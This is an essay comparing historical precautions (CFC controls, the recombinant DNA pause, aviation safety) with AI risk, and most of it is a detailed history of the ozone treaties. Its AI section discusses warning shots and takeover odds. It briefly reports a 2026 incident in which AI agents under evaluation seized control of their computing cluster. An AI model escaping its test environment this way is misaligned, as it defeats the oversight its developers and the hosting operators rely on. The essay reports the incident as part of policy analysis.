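# When early warnings about technology led to timely precaution: ozone, recombinant DNA, aviation and the comparison with AI

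## Warning, precaution and the four features to be tested

An early warning about a technology is a public, reasoned claim that the technology could do serious harm, made before the harm has happened or before anyone has proved that the technology caused it. Many such warnings went unheeded for years. Lead stayed in petrol, and DDT stayed in use on fields, long after scientists had good grounds for concern. A few warnings were heeded sooner. Governments restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the stable gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators, before the gases had destroyed most of the ozone they threatened. Biologists halted some of their own work on recombinant DNA, which joins pieces of DNA from different organisms, before any known accident. Airlines and their regulators learned to collect reports of near misses, events that could have caused an accident but did not. What made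 people act in time, and do the same conditions hold for advanced artificial intelligence?

Several works document the failures, notably the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second of two volumes of case histories. Most of its cases are what the Agency calls false negatives, where an early warning existed and nobody took preventive action. The Agency found few false positives, which are precautionary regulations that later turn out to have been unnecessary. This tally needs some caution because the Agency's editors and advisers picked the topics for a project about lateness. The cases show that long delays happen across very different hazards, but not how often. The Agency attributes the delays to the novelty of the hazards, poor evaluation of the evidence, opposition from the corporate and scientific establishments of the day, and institutions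 that favour the status quo.

Ozone appears in the first volume too, which is odd for a success story. *EEA draws key lessons from history on using precaution in policy-making* (2002), the European Environment Agency's press release for that volume, lists damage to the ozone layer beside mad cow disease among the cases behind its lessons. The response to CFCs can look late if one counts the years from the first warning and early if one counts the damage that the controls avoided, so the disagreement is less about the history than about what "in time" means.

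### What counts as acting in time

A precaution is a step in which people give something up to reduce a hazard before the harm it targets has occurred or been proved. A committee of inquiry may lead to a precaution but isn't one itself, because it requires no one to give anything up.

Lead time is the interval between the first credible public warning and the harm. Response time is the interval between that warning and a given control, voluntary or binding, so one warning can have several response times. Chemists published the warning about CFCs in 1974. The United States banned most spray-can uses four years later, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which set the first global limits, thirteen years after the warning.

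Action is timely if it comes before the main harm and at a scale that changes the outcome. The timing condition is roughly R + D < L, where R is the response time, D is the delay between a control and its effect, and L is the lead time. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so D can be long. A control can meet this condition and still be too small, as when one country bans spray cans but other countries' emissions continue. Deciding which harm counts as "main" takes judgement, but some ozone loss had happened before the Montreal Protocol, and a test that excluded all prior harm would leave very few cases to study.

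The formula also fails when the harm never occurs, because there is then no lead time to measure. No epidemic from recombinant DNA followed the biologists' warning, for example. The absence of harm looks the same whether the precaution worked or was unnecessary, so distinguishing the two requires separate evidence about what would have happened without the precaution.

Writers on AI apply a similar test to "warning shots", events that expose a danger without causing the full catastrophe. In *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, such an event counts as timely only if it comes while an effective preventive response is still possible. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* sets the deadline at a "point of no return", and even an accurate warning that persuades everyone can come after it.

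### Three kinds of warning

The warning about CFCs was a theoretical prediction, made before anyone had measured any ozone loss. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland argued that the gases would drift up to the stratosphere, break apart under ultraviolet light and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Scientists can check a prediction like this, and each new measurement strengthens or weakens the case for acting. But sceptics can always ask, sometimes reasonably, to wait for the next measurement.

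In the same year, a group of biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues to put off certain gene-splicing experiments that nobody had done yet, for fear that altered bacteria might escape and infect people. The group had no cases of harm to count and no theory precise enough to predict whether this would happen. But the hazard would not exist until somebody created it, and the scientists able to do so would read the letter.

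In aviation the warning is usually a pattern in near misses and accidents. In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew descended too early toward Dulles airport, outside Washington, and narrowly cleared the high ground. Weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the high ground. Because this evidence comes from real flights, few people dispute that the hazard exists, but it tends to come late. Aviation fits the idea of early warning least well, because many of its reforms followed deaths.

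The argument for including aviation anyway is that crashes recur, so a reform that follows one can still precede the next. Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, listed the fact that planes don't crash among three observations that make him a little more optimistic about AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*. The comparison works only for hazards that leave people alive, in charge and able to learn. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, point out that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe, one from which humanity never recovers, and conclude that such risks call for prevention rather than reaction. If they are right, aviation's methods apply to the smaller failures of AI systems but not to the largest.

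### Four features that could turn warning into action

An available substitute is another product or method that gives most of the benefit without the hazard, at a bearable cost. It makes it easier to act, because a government that bans a propellant burdens firms and customers much less if a pump or a different gas will do the job. One of the twelve lessons in the European Environment Agency's first volume is to evaluate alternatives alongside the product under appraisal. But the Agency also holds that well-designed precaution stimulates innovation. To the extent that it does, some substitutes exist because of the controls and cannot explain why governments adopted those controls.

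In a concentrated industry, a few firms or funders control most of the hazardous activity, so fewer people must agree. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, told Reed that one could probably list fewer than ten people whose agreement would be enough to slow AI down. They would include company heads, the leaders of a couple of countries and possibly some people in China. But he added that the company heads are interested only in steps that others take too. If each person insists on acting together, even a group this small can delay for a long time. A few firms can also organise resistance as easily as agreement, and the Agency describes businesses that ignored early warnings and manufactured doubt about the science behind them.

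Self-restraint by scientists means that researchers limit their own work before any law requires it. A request from respected colleagues can take effect as soon as people read it, whereas legislation can take years. But self-restraint binds only those who choose to comply, for as long as they choose to, and it presumably gets harder to sustain once investors and employers have money in the work.

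Causal evidence consists of observations or experiments that tie the technology to the harm, rather than a theoretical prediction. Once it exists, doubt about whether the hazard is real no longer justifies delay. But such evidence has not been enough by itself to produce timely action. In nine case histories, from leaded petrol to DDT, the Agency found "more than sufficient evidence for much earlier action". Causal evidence is also not always necessary, since the biologists of 1974 paused without any. Waiting for it can use up the lead time, and the last of the Agency's twelve lessons is to avoid "paralysis by analysis" when there are reasonable grounds for concern.

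Other factors plausibly matter too. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* looks at whether the event is visceral, sudden, and surprising enough to change people's beliefs. Harm that builds up gradually may never produce a moment at which anyone feels obliged to respond. With only three histories and four features, a feature common to all three histories could be a cause or a coincidence. The Agency's failures are a useful comparison, because a feature that was just as present in those cases cannot explain much.

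### Whether anyone would use the time in AI

How much these histories can teach about AI depends on how AI develops. *Preparing for a warning shot* recounts that early arguments about AI safety often assumed the world would pass quickly from apparent safety to disaster, with no public display of misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend). On that assumption, there is almost no time between the first clear sign and the harm, so a response like the ozone treaties is impossible. If AI advances gradually, warnings may come early enough to act on.

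*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* goes further, arguing that time during such an advance is more useful than time before it, because researchers could experiment on very powerful systems and because governments, which tend to regulate in response to events, need time to draft and adopt rules. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* judges gradual progress more likely to end well but not unambiguously safer, since capable AI would bring large economic and probably social changes along the way.

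In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah argued that AI systems will probably fail in lesser ways before they fail in ways that could cause extinction, and that researchers will respond by fixing the underlying fault instead of making a superficial fix and redeploying. In a December 2025 interview with Wiblin, he still expected to see problems coming, but he acknowledged some risk when systems first become powerful enough to take over.

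Nate Soares, a long-standing pessimist about AI, expects governments to waste a warning shot. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), he observed that a pandemic had killed tens of millions of people, yet the world had come nowhere near banning gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. He reasoned that if governments cannot restrain a field with so little money behind it, they will not restrain AI, where the commercial pressure is enormous and the argument for expecting catastrophe is more abstract.

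A third position is that a response is possible but unlikely to be enough. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers build as fast as they can. He hoped the chance would be much lower with realistic policy responses, but still called the risk "exceptionally high".

Shah and Soares could both turn out right, because they are partly talking about different people. Shah's prediction concerns researchers and their employers, and Soares's concerns governments. Shah's main example is fairness. Once people noticed that AI systems could be unfair, a great deal of research followed. He conceded that developers kept deploying the systems in the meantime, which he thought was correct because the benefits outweighed the harm. This is decent evidence that the field investigates its failures, but weak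 evidence of precaution, because nobody had to hold a product back.

Soares's example has the opposite defect of being a single case. Readers replied with others in which governments took sensible or at least strong action, sometimes before any harm occurred. They cited the repair of the Y2K bug, the tracking of asteroids, and the Nunn–Lugar programme, under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. A defender of Soares replied that advanced AI is a much harder problem than anything governments have yet handled. The disagreement is about how closely these cases resemble AI, and the same difficulty applies to ozone and recombinant DNA. Shah told AI Impacts that historical case studies could change his mind about how the AI community will deal with problems as they arise.

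People also have to recognise a warning before they can use the time it gives them. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* defines a convincing warning shot as an event after which more than half of policy-makers want to stop AI development. One researcher told its author that an AI taking control of a data centre would change his mind, but the author thought this would probably be too late. Something similar has since happened in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, when agents that OpenAI was testing gained control of the computing cluster running their evaluation. The episode features prominently in Christiano's lectures. In a lecture covered by BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he also described October's surge of AI results in mathematics as, for many people, "an extremely alarming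 warning shot".

American politics after these events gives some support to both camps. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, an open work of advocacy from late 2026, reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. But President Trump opposes any binding regulation of AI, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 members of the House.

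The time available may be short compared with the older cases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox in 2026 that his median estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. That is about two years from December 2026, compared with thirteen between the CFC warning and the Montreal Protocol. His proposal, "Plan A", would replace the AI race with roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development. Lead time in AI therefore depends partly on choice, and much of that choice lies with the companies and governments being warned.

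## The warning about chlorofluorocarbons, 1974 to 1985

In 1974 manufacturers were making about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two most common CFCs, CFCl₃ and CF₂Cl₂, mainly as spray-can propellants and refrigerants. The gases appealed to manufacturers because they do not burn, have very low toxicity and react with almost nothing. Americans bought about 1.5 billion spray cans of cosmetics and 700 million of household products in 1972, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges*. Molina and Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, investigated where the gases go after release and published their answer in *Nature* in June 1974.

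### How CFCs destroy ozone

Other chemists had already found both gases throughout the lower atmosphere, in amounts that roughly matched everything industry had ever produced, so evidently very little was removing them. Molina and Rowland checked the usual ways a pollutant leaves the air and found none that works quickly on CFCs. The gases barely dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out. They do not absorb the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere, so it cannot break them down. Hydroxyl (OH), the reactive fragment that removes methane, cannot break them down either, because the reaction would need too much energy. There was also no sign that the oceans or living things take up much of them.

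That leaves slow mixing upwards. Between about 20 and 40 kilometres the gases meet ultraviolet light of 175 to 220 nanometres, which falls in a gap between the wavelengths that oxygen and ozone absorb most strongly. This light splits off a chlorine atom:

CFCl₃ + ultraviolet light → CFCl₂ + Cl

The remaining fragment probably releases more chlorine, and Molina and Rowland reckoned that each molecule of CFCl₃ supplies between two and three atoms in all. Each atom can then go through a pair of reactions:

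Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Net: O + O₃ → 2 O₂

The chlorine atom is a catalyst because it comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again. The net reaction also removes more ozone than it appears to, because the free oxygen atom usually comes from an ozone molecule split by light and would otherwise tend to form ozone again. In *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion*, the atmospheric chemist Ralph Cicerone included the splitting of ozone by light and wrote the net result as two ozone molecules becoming three oxygen molecules.

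A chlorine atom can drop out of the cycle by reacting with methane to form hydrogen chloride (HCl), which does not destroy ozone. But hydroxyl can set the chlorine free again:

OH + HCl → H₂O + Cl

A chlorine atom stops destroying ozone for good only when it drifts back down to the lower atmosphere, in HCl or ClO, and leaves the air there. By then it has destroyed about 10,000 ozone molecules, according to a Columbia University summary of the paper. Cicerone explained that such a long chain reaction allows a substance present at parts per billion to control the amount of another present at ten parts per million.

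To judge the scale, Molina and Rowland compared CFCs with supersonic aircraft, whose exhaust had worried atmospheric scientists a few years earlier. At 1972 production rates, CFCs would eventually release about as many chlorine atoms as the number of nitric oxide molecules from aircraft expected to cut total ozone by 6 percent. ClO also reacts with oxygen atoms six times as fast as the corresponding nitrogen compound does. The *Nature* paper gives no percentage for ozone loss from CFCs, although Resources' *Aerosol Sprays Timing the Phaseout*, an article from about two years later, credits Molina and Rowland with a forecast of 7 to 13 percent within 15 years.

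Molina and Rowland calculated that the gases last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere, and that at constant release rates their concentrations would climb to 10 to 30 times the levels at the time. Gas already released would keep rising into the stratosphere for years, so any observed effect on ozone would probably get worse for some time, even if releases fell. Waiting to measure a loss before acting would therefore allow a larger one.

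They also admitted that their calculations covered only reactions between gases, because chemists knew essentially nothing about what chlorine compounds might do on the surfaces of particles in the stratosphere.

### Acting on a theory

American officials waited at first. In June 1975 a federal task force put off any decision on CFCs until the National Academy of Sciences reported. In July the Consumer Product Safety Commission rejected a request for action from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, because it considered the evidence insufficient. But Johnson Wax, the country's fifth-largest maker of aerosol sprays, announced in June that it would stop using CFCs, and Oregon became the first state to ban them in sprays. These dates come from *Additional Dates of Interest*, part of a timeline from the New Jersey Institute of Technology.

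Shoppers also acted without waiting for the Academy. World use of CFCs had been growing by about 10 percent a year, but Resources reports that it fell by about 15 percent from 1974 to 1975 because of the bad publicity. The whole fall took place in the United States. Since Americans accounted for about half of world use, their consumption must have dropped by roughly 30 percent, with almost no law requiring it.

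The Academy's September 1976 report supported the theory and estimated that continued releases at the 1973 rate would eventually destroy between 2 and 20 percent of stratospheric ozone, with 7 percent as the best estimate. The loss would start at about 0.1 percent a year and reach 3.5 percent after 50 years. Nobody had observed any loss yet. Past releases were thought to have already cut ozone by 0.5 percent, but natural fluctuations of up to 5 percent in either direction would have hidden a change that small.

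The Academy called some regulation "almost certain to be necessary at some time", but it thought that waiting two years for better measurements would do little damage. It calculated that halving CFC use in 1979 instead of 1977 would change the ozone loss at any later date by at most a sixth of one percent. The delay might cause fewer than five extra deaths a year, more than a century later.

Federal agencies followed the first half of the advice. Within a month the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had announced plans to phase CFCs out of most sprays. In November the CPSC granted the Natural Resources Defense Council's petition, sixteen months after turning the group away. The FDA also ordered warning labels on cans to encourage people to cut back while the rules were pending. The agencies issued the final rules on 17 March 1978. Manufacturers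 had to stop making CFCs for most sprays on 15 October, stop filling cans with them on 15 December, and stop shipping such cans between states on 15 April 1979. The agencies had declined to wait two years before deciding. The procedure took about two years anyway, but companies knew from late 1976 what was coming and could prepare.

Sweden had moved slightly earlier. Today in Conservation's *Sweden Bans CFCs in Aerosols (1978)* (2018) dates its decision to January 1978 and says Canada, Norway and Denmark quickly followed with bans. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978) suggests a slower pace. It reports that in October 1978 Sweden's ban was not due to start until 30 June 1979, Canada had achieved only a voluntary reduction and was still drafting regulations, and the Netherlands required a label.

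EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993) credits the 1978 ban with cutting American use of CFCs in aerosols by about 95 percent, which removed nearly half of the country's total CFC consumption. The ban probably deserves somewhat less credit, because releases from American aerosols had already fallen by roughly 40 percent, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, before any federal prohibition took effect. Consumers and some companies had begun the move away from CFCs, and the law completed it and prevented a return.

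### Why the spray-can bans were cheap

Most of the substitutes were already on sale when the agencies published their proposed timetable in 1977. American companies were selling 2.4 billion aerosol cans a year, and only a third to a half of them contained CFCs. The rest used other propellants. CPSC reported that products without CFCs typically cost 8 to 19 cents less. EPA estimated that the aerosol industry might lose $169 million to $267 million a year for four years, while consumers might save $58 million to $240 million a year. Because these forecast ranges overlap, the net cost to the country may have been close to zero.

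The substitutes had drawbacks, which Resources described. Hydrocarbon propellants were cheap and behaved much like CFCs, but they caught fire easily. Compressed gases such as carbon dioxide lost pressure as the can emptied. Hand pumps could not produce such a fine, even mist. People could tolerate these faults in a deodorant, but the agencies granted exemptions for products where they could not, such as asthma inhalers and some aircraft maintenance sprays.

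It also helped that regulators could remove a large share of the emissions without restricting anything people badly needed. Antiperspirants, deodorants and hair products accounted for over half of worldwide releases, while home refrigeration, which matters much more to human health, accounted for less than 1 percent.

These alternatives existed before the rules, so they can help to explain why the government acted and which companies resisted. Firms that filled aerosol cans could switch propellants, as Johnson Wax did, but the five American producers of the gases, including DuPont, stood to lose the sales.

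### Why action stalled

In 1977 the agencies promised to propose rules the following year for refrigerators, air conditioners and other non-propellant uses. In October 1978 EPA still expected to decide in 1979 whether such controls were needed. No comparable controls followed. EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993) has no entry between March 1978 and the signing of the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

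Meanwhile, use in refrigeration, foams and solvents grew, and by 1985 the United States was consuming more CFCs than it had before 1974. If consumption grows by 10 percent a year, as world CFC use had until 1974, it returns to its old level about seven years after a one-off cut of half. The spray-can bans came in time, and without them the atmosphere would have held more chlorine by 1985. But they were too small to change the outcome, because they did not limit growth in other uses or in other countries.

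The bans on CFC sprays were hard to extend to other uses and other countries. A refrigerator is designed around its coolant, so changing the gas is harder than putting a pump on a bottle of hair spray. Governments outside North America and Scandinavia were also less convinced that they needed to act. Most European countries and Japan had been cautious about acting in 1976, and when the European Economic Community did act, in 1980, it limited the production and use of CFCs instead of banning sprays. A production cap has no effect until output reaches it, so it may not cause any immediate reduction. In the international talks that followed, the Community preferred a production cap, while the countries that had banned sprays wanted others to do the same. Each side was proposing roughly what it had already done at home, so it would have had to change little.

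The science also seemed to be shifting. After 1976 the Academy revised its estimate of the eventual ozone loss three times:

| Year of report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | about 7 percent (range 2 to 20) |
| 1979 | 16.5 percent |
| 1982 | 5 to 9 percent |
| 1984 | 2 to 4 percent |

The 1979 figure comes from *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980), which also reports that the panel expected half the loss to come within 30 years. Jacobs also described doubts in a British government study about whether such estimates meant much. The figures for 1982 and 1984 come from the NJIT timeline. When the 1982 report appeared, Science News' *Ozone Depletion* (1982) had "Estimates Halved" in its headline.

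The changes came mainly from new laboratory measurements of reaction rates. Between 1979 and 1981, for example, chemists found that several reactions that use up hydroxyl are faster than they had thought. With less hydroxyl in the lower stratosphere, more chlorine stays locked in hydrogen chloride and less of it destroys ozone. Modellers also began to include other gases whose concentrations were rising, such as carbon dioxide, which cools the stratosphere and so slows the reactions that destroy ozone.

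The change in total ozone was hard to predict because it is the difference between two opposing effects. Models of the period predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy about half of the ozone at a height of 40 kilometres. But when the upper layers thin, more ultraviolet light gets through and can produce extra ozone lower down, where most of the ozone is. A modest change in either effect can therefore change the result considerably. In a paper appended to the National Research Council's *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (1982), the Academy's third assessment, Cicerone thought the total might eventually change only slightly, but he saw no serious doubt about the damage at 40 kilometres. Field measurements had supported every element of the original hypothesis, and it had held up through more than seven years of re-examination.

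So scientists were uncertain about the size of the loss but hardly about the mechanism, and all the later estimates fell within the range the Academy had given in 1976. But an official who followed only the headline number saw it double and then fall by more than three quarters. In 1984, a predicted loss of 2 to 4 percent, many decades away, was a reasonable basis for putting other problems first. The estimate was still unreliable, because the models left out reactions on the surfaces of particles, a gap Molina and Rowland had pointed out ten years earlier. Those reactions later turned out to drive the ozone loss over Antarctica.

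### From research meetings to the Vienna Convention

International work on ozone began as an effort to coordinate research. In March 1977, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) held a meeting in Washington where experts were to review the subject, list the studies in progress and agree on how to divide the work, according to its *Ozone Layer Proceedings of Meeting of Experts* (1979). A UNEP committee on the ozone layer then met regularly to assess the evidence. In April 1983, the committee said that the ultimate test of the theory was whether long-term changes in ozone could be detected, according to UNEP's *Report of the Sixth Session* (1983).

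This is reasonable as science, but it would have been a very demanding condition for regulation. On the Academy's best estimate in 1976, the ozone loss after 50 years would still have been smaller than the natural fluctuations. Statistical analysis of long records can detect a trend well before it exceeds those fluctuations, but on the lower estimates of the 1980s, detection would still have taken a long time, and CFCs would have kept accumulating. The Academy was right that a two-year delay would do little harm, but the same argument can be made again after two years, and the harm adds up if governments keep accepting it.

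In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which called for more research and the exchange of information. According to NJIT, the negotiators had also tried and failed to agree on worldwide controls on CFCs. The Convention allowed its parties to add protocols later, which proved useful, but it did not itself require anyone to give up CFCs. In the seven years since the American aerosol rule, governments had achieved little beyond further spray-can bans and the European limits of 1980. Two months after the signing, a British team reported in *Nature* that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring.

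## How the Montreal Protocol was agreed in 1987

British scientists Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin had compared ozone readings going back to 1957 from the Halley Bay research station in Antarctica. By the early 1980s, ozone levels there in September and October, the start of the southern spring, were about 40 percent lower than in the 1960s. The ozone layer recovered later in each spring, but the seasonal losses had grown quickly since about 1979. A year before their paper appeared, the National Academy of Sciences had expected an eventual worldwide loss of only a few percent.

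The team that found the Antarctic ozone hole hesitated to publish the result because it was so far from what anyone expected, according to Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*. Richard Benedick, who had been the chief American negotiator of the treaty, was describing its history to a Senate committee. By his account, American and Japanese satellites had passed over the hole, but it went unnoticed because programmers had set the computers to discard readings so far below the models' predictions. Chlorine over Antarctica had roughly tripled from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion with no visible effect on ozone. The collapse began only when chlorine passed about 2 parts per billion, so nobody could have foreseen it by extending the earlier trend.

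### How much the ozone hole mattered

Benedick gives the Antarctic ozone hole a smaller role in the treaty than popular histories do. He testified that most scientists treated it as an anomaly during the negotiations, because the models did not predict it and it might have had a natural cause. Measurements elsewhere gave little support for controls. Thirty years of records showed no statistically significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live, and the few readings of ultraviolet light at ground level had fallen.

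The treaty's terms support Benedick's account of it as foresight rather than a reaction to a disaster, though he had some reason to present it that way. Negotiators settled on a 50 percent cut in CFCs partly because models suggested that this would keep ozone loss very small, but those models could not reproduce the Antarctic ozone hole. Scientists later worked out that even holding chlorine at its existing level would make the Antarctic loss permanent. Delegates who believed that CFCs were causing the hole would have found it hard to defend cutting them by only half.

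The Antarctic ozone hole changed the politics. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) calls it "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one" and argues that the image of a hole drew attention that a gradual decline never could have. In the spring of 1986, while scientists were still arguing about the cause, environmental groups demanded immediate cuts, and Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, said that society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) also gives the vividness of the discovery a significant role, but treats a detailed scientific review from 1986 as perhaps equally important. That review concluded that continued growth in CFC use would cause large losses of ozone, a conclusion that did not depend on the Antarctic findings.

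The discovery of the ozone hole probably helps explain why governments that had failed to agree on any controls in March 1985 agreed on substantial cuts thirty months later. It cannot explain why the talks began, because the American government had supported international controls since 1983, two years before Farman's paper appeared.

Proof of the cause came just after the treaty. In September 1987, while delegates negotiated in Montreal, scientists were studying the air over Antarctica with balloons, satellites, a DC-8 airliner converted into a laboratory and a modified U-2 spy plane. About two weeks after the signing on 16 September, they announced high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss so far. The aircraft had detected chlorine monoxide (ClO), a product of the reactions that Molina and Rowland had described. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group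 set up by NASA, confirmed the link and reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent since 1969, and by up to 6 percent in winter.

Governments signed the Protocol before anyone had proved what was causing the most dramatic damage, the ozone loss over Antarctica. The Protocol was therefore a precaution even there, although the harm had already started.

### Why DuPont changed its position

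In the mid-1970s DuPont owned more than half of American capacity for making CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. By 1988 it was selling about $600 million of them a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. But Jehn points out in a 2026 blog post about the treaty that CFCs were just one of many chemicals their manufacturers made. They were also not very profitable. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the collapse of the American spray-can market left factories with spare capacity and kept inflation-adjusted prices flat for more than a decade. American producers also lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market as a result, while European companies kept selling CFCs for sprays.

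DuPont began looking for substitutes in the mid-1970s, and in 1980 it published a list of compounds that could replace CFCs in some uses. Then it stopped paying for the research. The substitutes cost more, so customers would not buy them while CFCs were legal. The Academy's estimates of ozone loss were also falling, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules, so DuPont had little reason to develop the substitutes further. Chemists knew which molecules might work, but nobody had finished testing them for toxicity or built factories to make them in volume.

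In June 1986 two of the company's scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the evidence again. The earlier reassurance had depended on CFC production staying roughly level, but production was growing again, and forecasters expected it to keep growing by several percent a year indefinitely. At 3 percent a year, output triples in about 37 years and reaches five times its starting level in about 54. Steed and McFarland found that growth would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tried. They reached this conclusion by changing the assumption about how much CFC people would use, without any new chemistry.

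That September the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of about 500 companies that made or used CFCs, accepted the idea of international limits, and DuPont followed. DuPont maintained publicly that current emissions posed no immediate hazard. But every model now predicted significant ozone loss if emissions rose to three to five times their current level, and scientists could not specify a safe rate of growth. The company therefore supported a protocol to limit emissions worldwide. It estimated that substitutes could be sold in volume in about five years if buyers and sellers had the right incentives.

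DuPont supported only a limit on the growth of CFCs, not a cut. Benedick recalled that American industry fully endorsed President Reagan's strong position for the final negotiation. But the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* reported that when delegates reached agreement in Montreal, a DuPont spokeswoman was still saying the treaty did not need to impose cutbacks. She expected alternatives to take five to seven years and to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe explain that DuPont accepted the 50 percent cut because it preferred a diluted international agreement to stricter rules at home.

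The company kept this position for six more months. *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace paper critical of the company, quotes a letter of 4 March 1988 in which its chairman, Richard Heckert, told senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic reductions. The Ozone Trends Panel, on which McFarland was the only member from industry, reported in mid-March. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out the most damaging CFCs entirely. Its own analysis now suggested that the rate of ozone destruction would more than double over the next century even with the treaty in force.

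### Evidence or commercial advantage

DuPont's executives attributed both decisions to science. One later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week the company decided on the phase-out. In December 1986 Montague, who edited an environmental newsletter, quoted a spokesman who gave the Antarctic ozone loss as one reason for the first decision. But DuPont's formal statement of September 1986 does not mention Antarctica.

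Maxwell and Briscoe give more weight to commercial motives. DuPont projected that the substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price of the two most common CFCs, and few companies had the engineering skill to make them. But there would be a market for the substitutes only if governments restricted CFCs, and restrictions in the United States alone would have shifted more sales to foreign competitors. International limits would create the market without putting American producers at that disadvantage. European officials suspected that American producers had already developed substitutes in secret.

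Neither the scientific evidence nor the prospect of selling substitutes was enough to win DuPont over in 1980, which is a problem for both explanations. DuPont helped to organise the Alliance that year to fight EPA's plan to regulate more uses of CFCs, although a ban then would also have created a market for the substitutes it had just listed. The scientific warning was hardly weaker at the time, since the Academy had recently raised its estimate of the eventual ozone loss.

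By 1986 DuPont also expected regulation whatever it did. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85 percent cut would stop chlorine from building up, and both Steed and the head of the Alliance thought strict American rules were inevitable unless industry acted first. DuPont had its reputation to protect, because it had promised in the 1970s to stop making CFCs if research showed they were dangerous. Three senators wrote to remind the company of this promise shortly before the 1988 announcement, although DuPont denied that their letter made any difference. Fear of lawsuits may have added to the pressure, but Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, give far more weight to the threat of regulation.

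The most plausible account combines these motives. Weak profits and the prospect of a new market meant that DuPont could afford to give up CFCs. The evidence made delay difficult, largely because it was going to lead to regulation. The evidence also best explains the March 1988 decision, which came within ten days of the panel's report and three weeks after DuPont's chairman had defended the opposite view. Even then, a DuPont vice-president wanted to move quickly so that the company would get credit before its competitors did.

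DuPont's commercial bet paid off less well than the company had hoped. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or to methods that needed no cleaning, which undercut the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Congress also taxed the windfall profits from the restricted supply.

European producers took longer to accept limits. Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries, France's Atochem and Germany's Hoechst had kept their spray-can customers, so they had more to lose and less reason to look for alternatives. They also strongly influenced their governments' positions. Company executives often sat on official delegations, and Benedick recalled finding a European Community negotiating instruction written on Atochem's letterhead. Because the industry was so concentrated, one company's change of position could shift the American debate, and a few companies could delay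 the Europeans.

### What the United States expected to gain

In early 1987 the American government was divided. The EPA wanted deep cuts, while the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews the cost of regulations, was sceptical. Some officials played down the danger and were widely ridiculed for suggesting that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. The Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask for an immediate freeze, a prompt cut of at least half and the eventual elimination of nearly all the chemicals. President Reagan finally decided in favour of strong controls.

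A study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers also helped settle the argument. The Council concluded that the value of preventing deaths from skin cancer far exceeded the cost of controls, whether that cost was estimated by EPA or by industry. Sunstein reproduces EPA's figures from the time, which compare the treaty with the United States making the same cuts alone.

| Effect on the United States, billions of 1985 dollars | Acting alone | Under the treaty |
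|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 1,352 | 3,554 |

The United States would have gained about $65 for each dollar it spent acting alone, and about $170 for each dollar it spent under the treaty. Other countries' participation was worth $2,202 billion to Americans, at no extra cost to them.

EPA projected that, with no controls, the world would lose 15.7 percent of its ozone by 2050. American cuts alone would reduce the loss to 10.4 percent, and the treaty would reduce it to 1.9 percent. By 2100, the loss would be 50 percent with no controls, 49 percent with American cuts alone and 1.2 percent under the treaty. The United States could therefore delay some of the loss for several decades by acting alone, but growth elsewhere would eventually cancel almost all of the gain.

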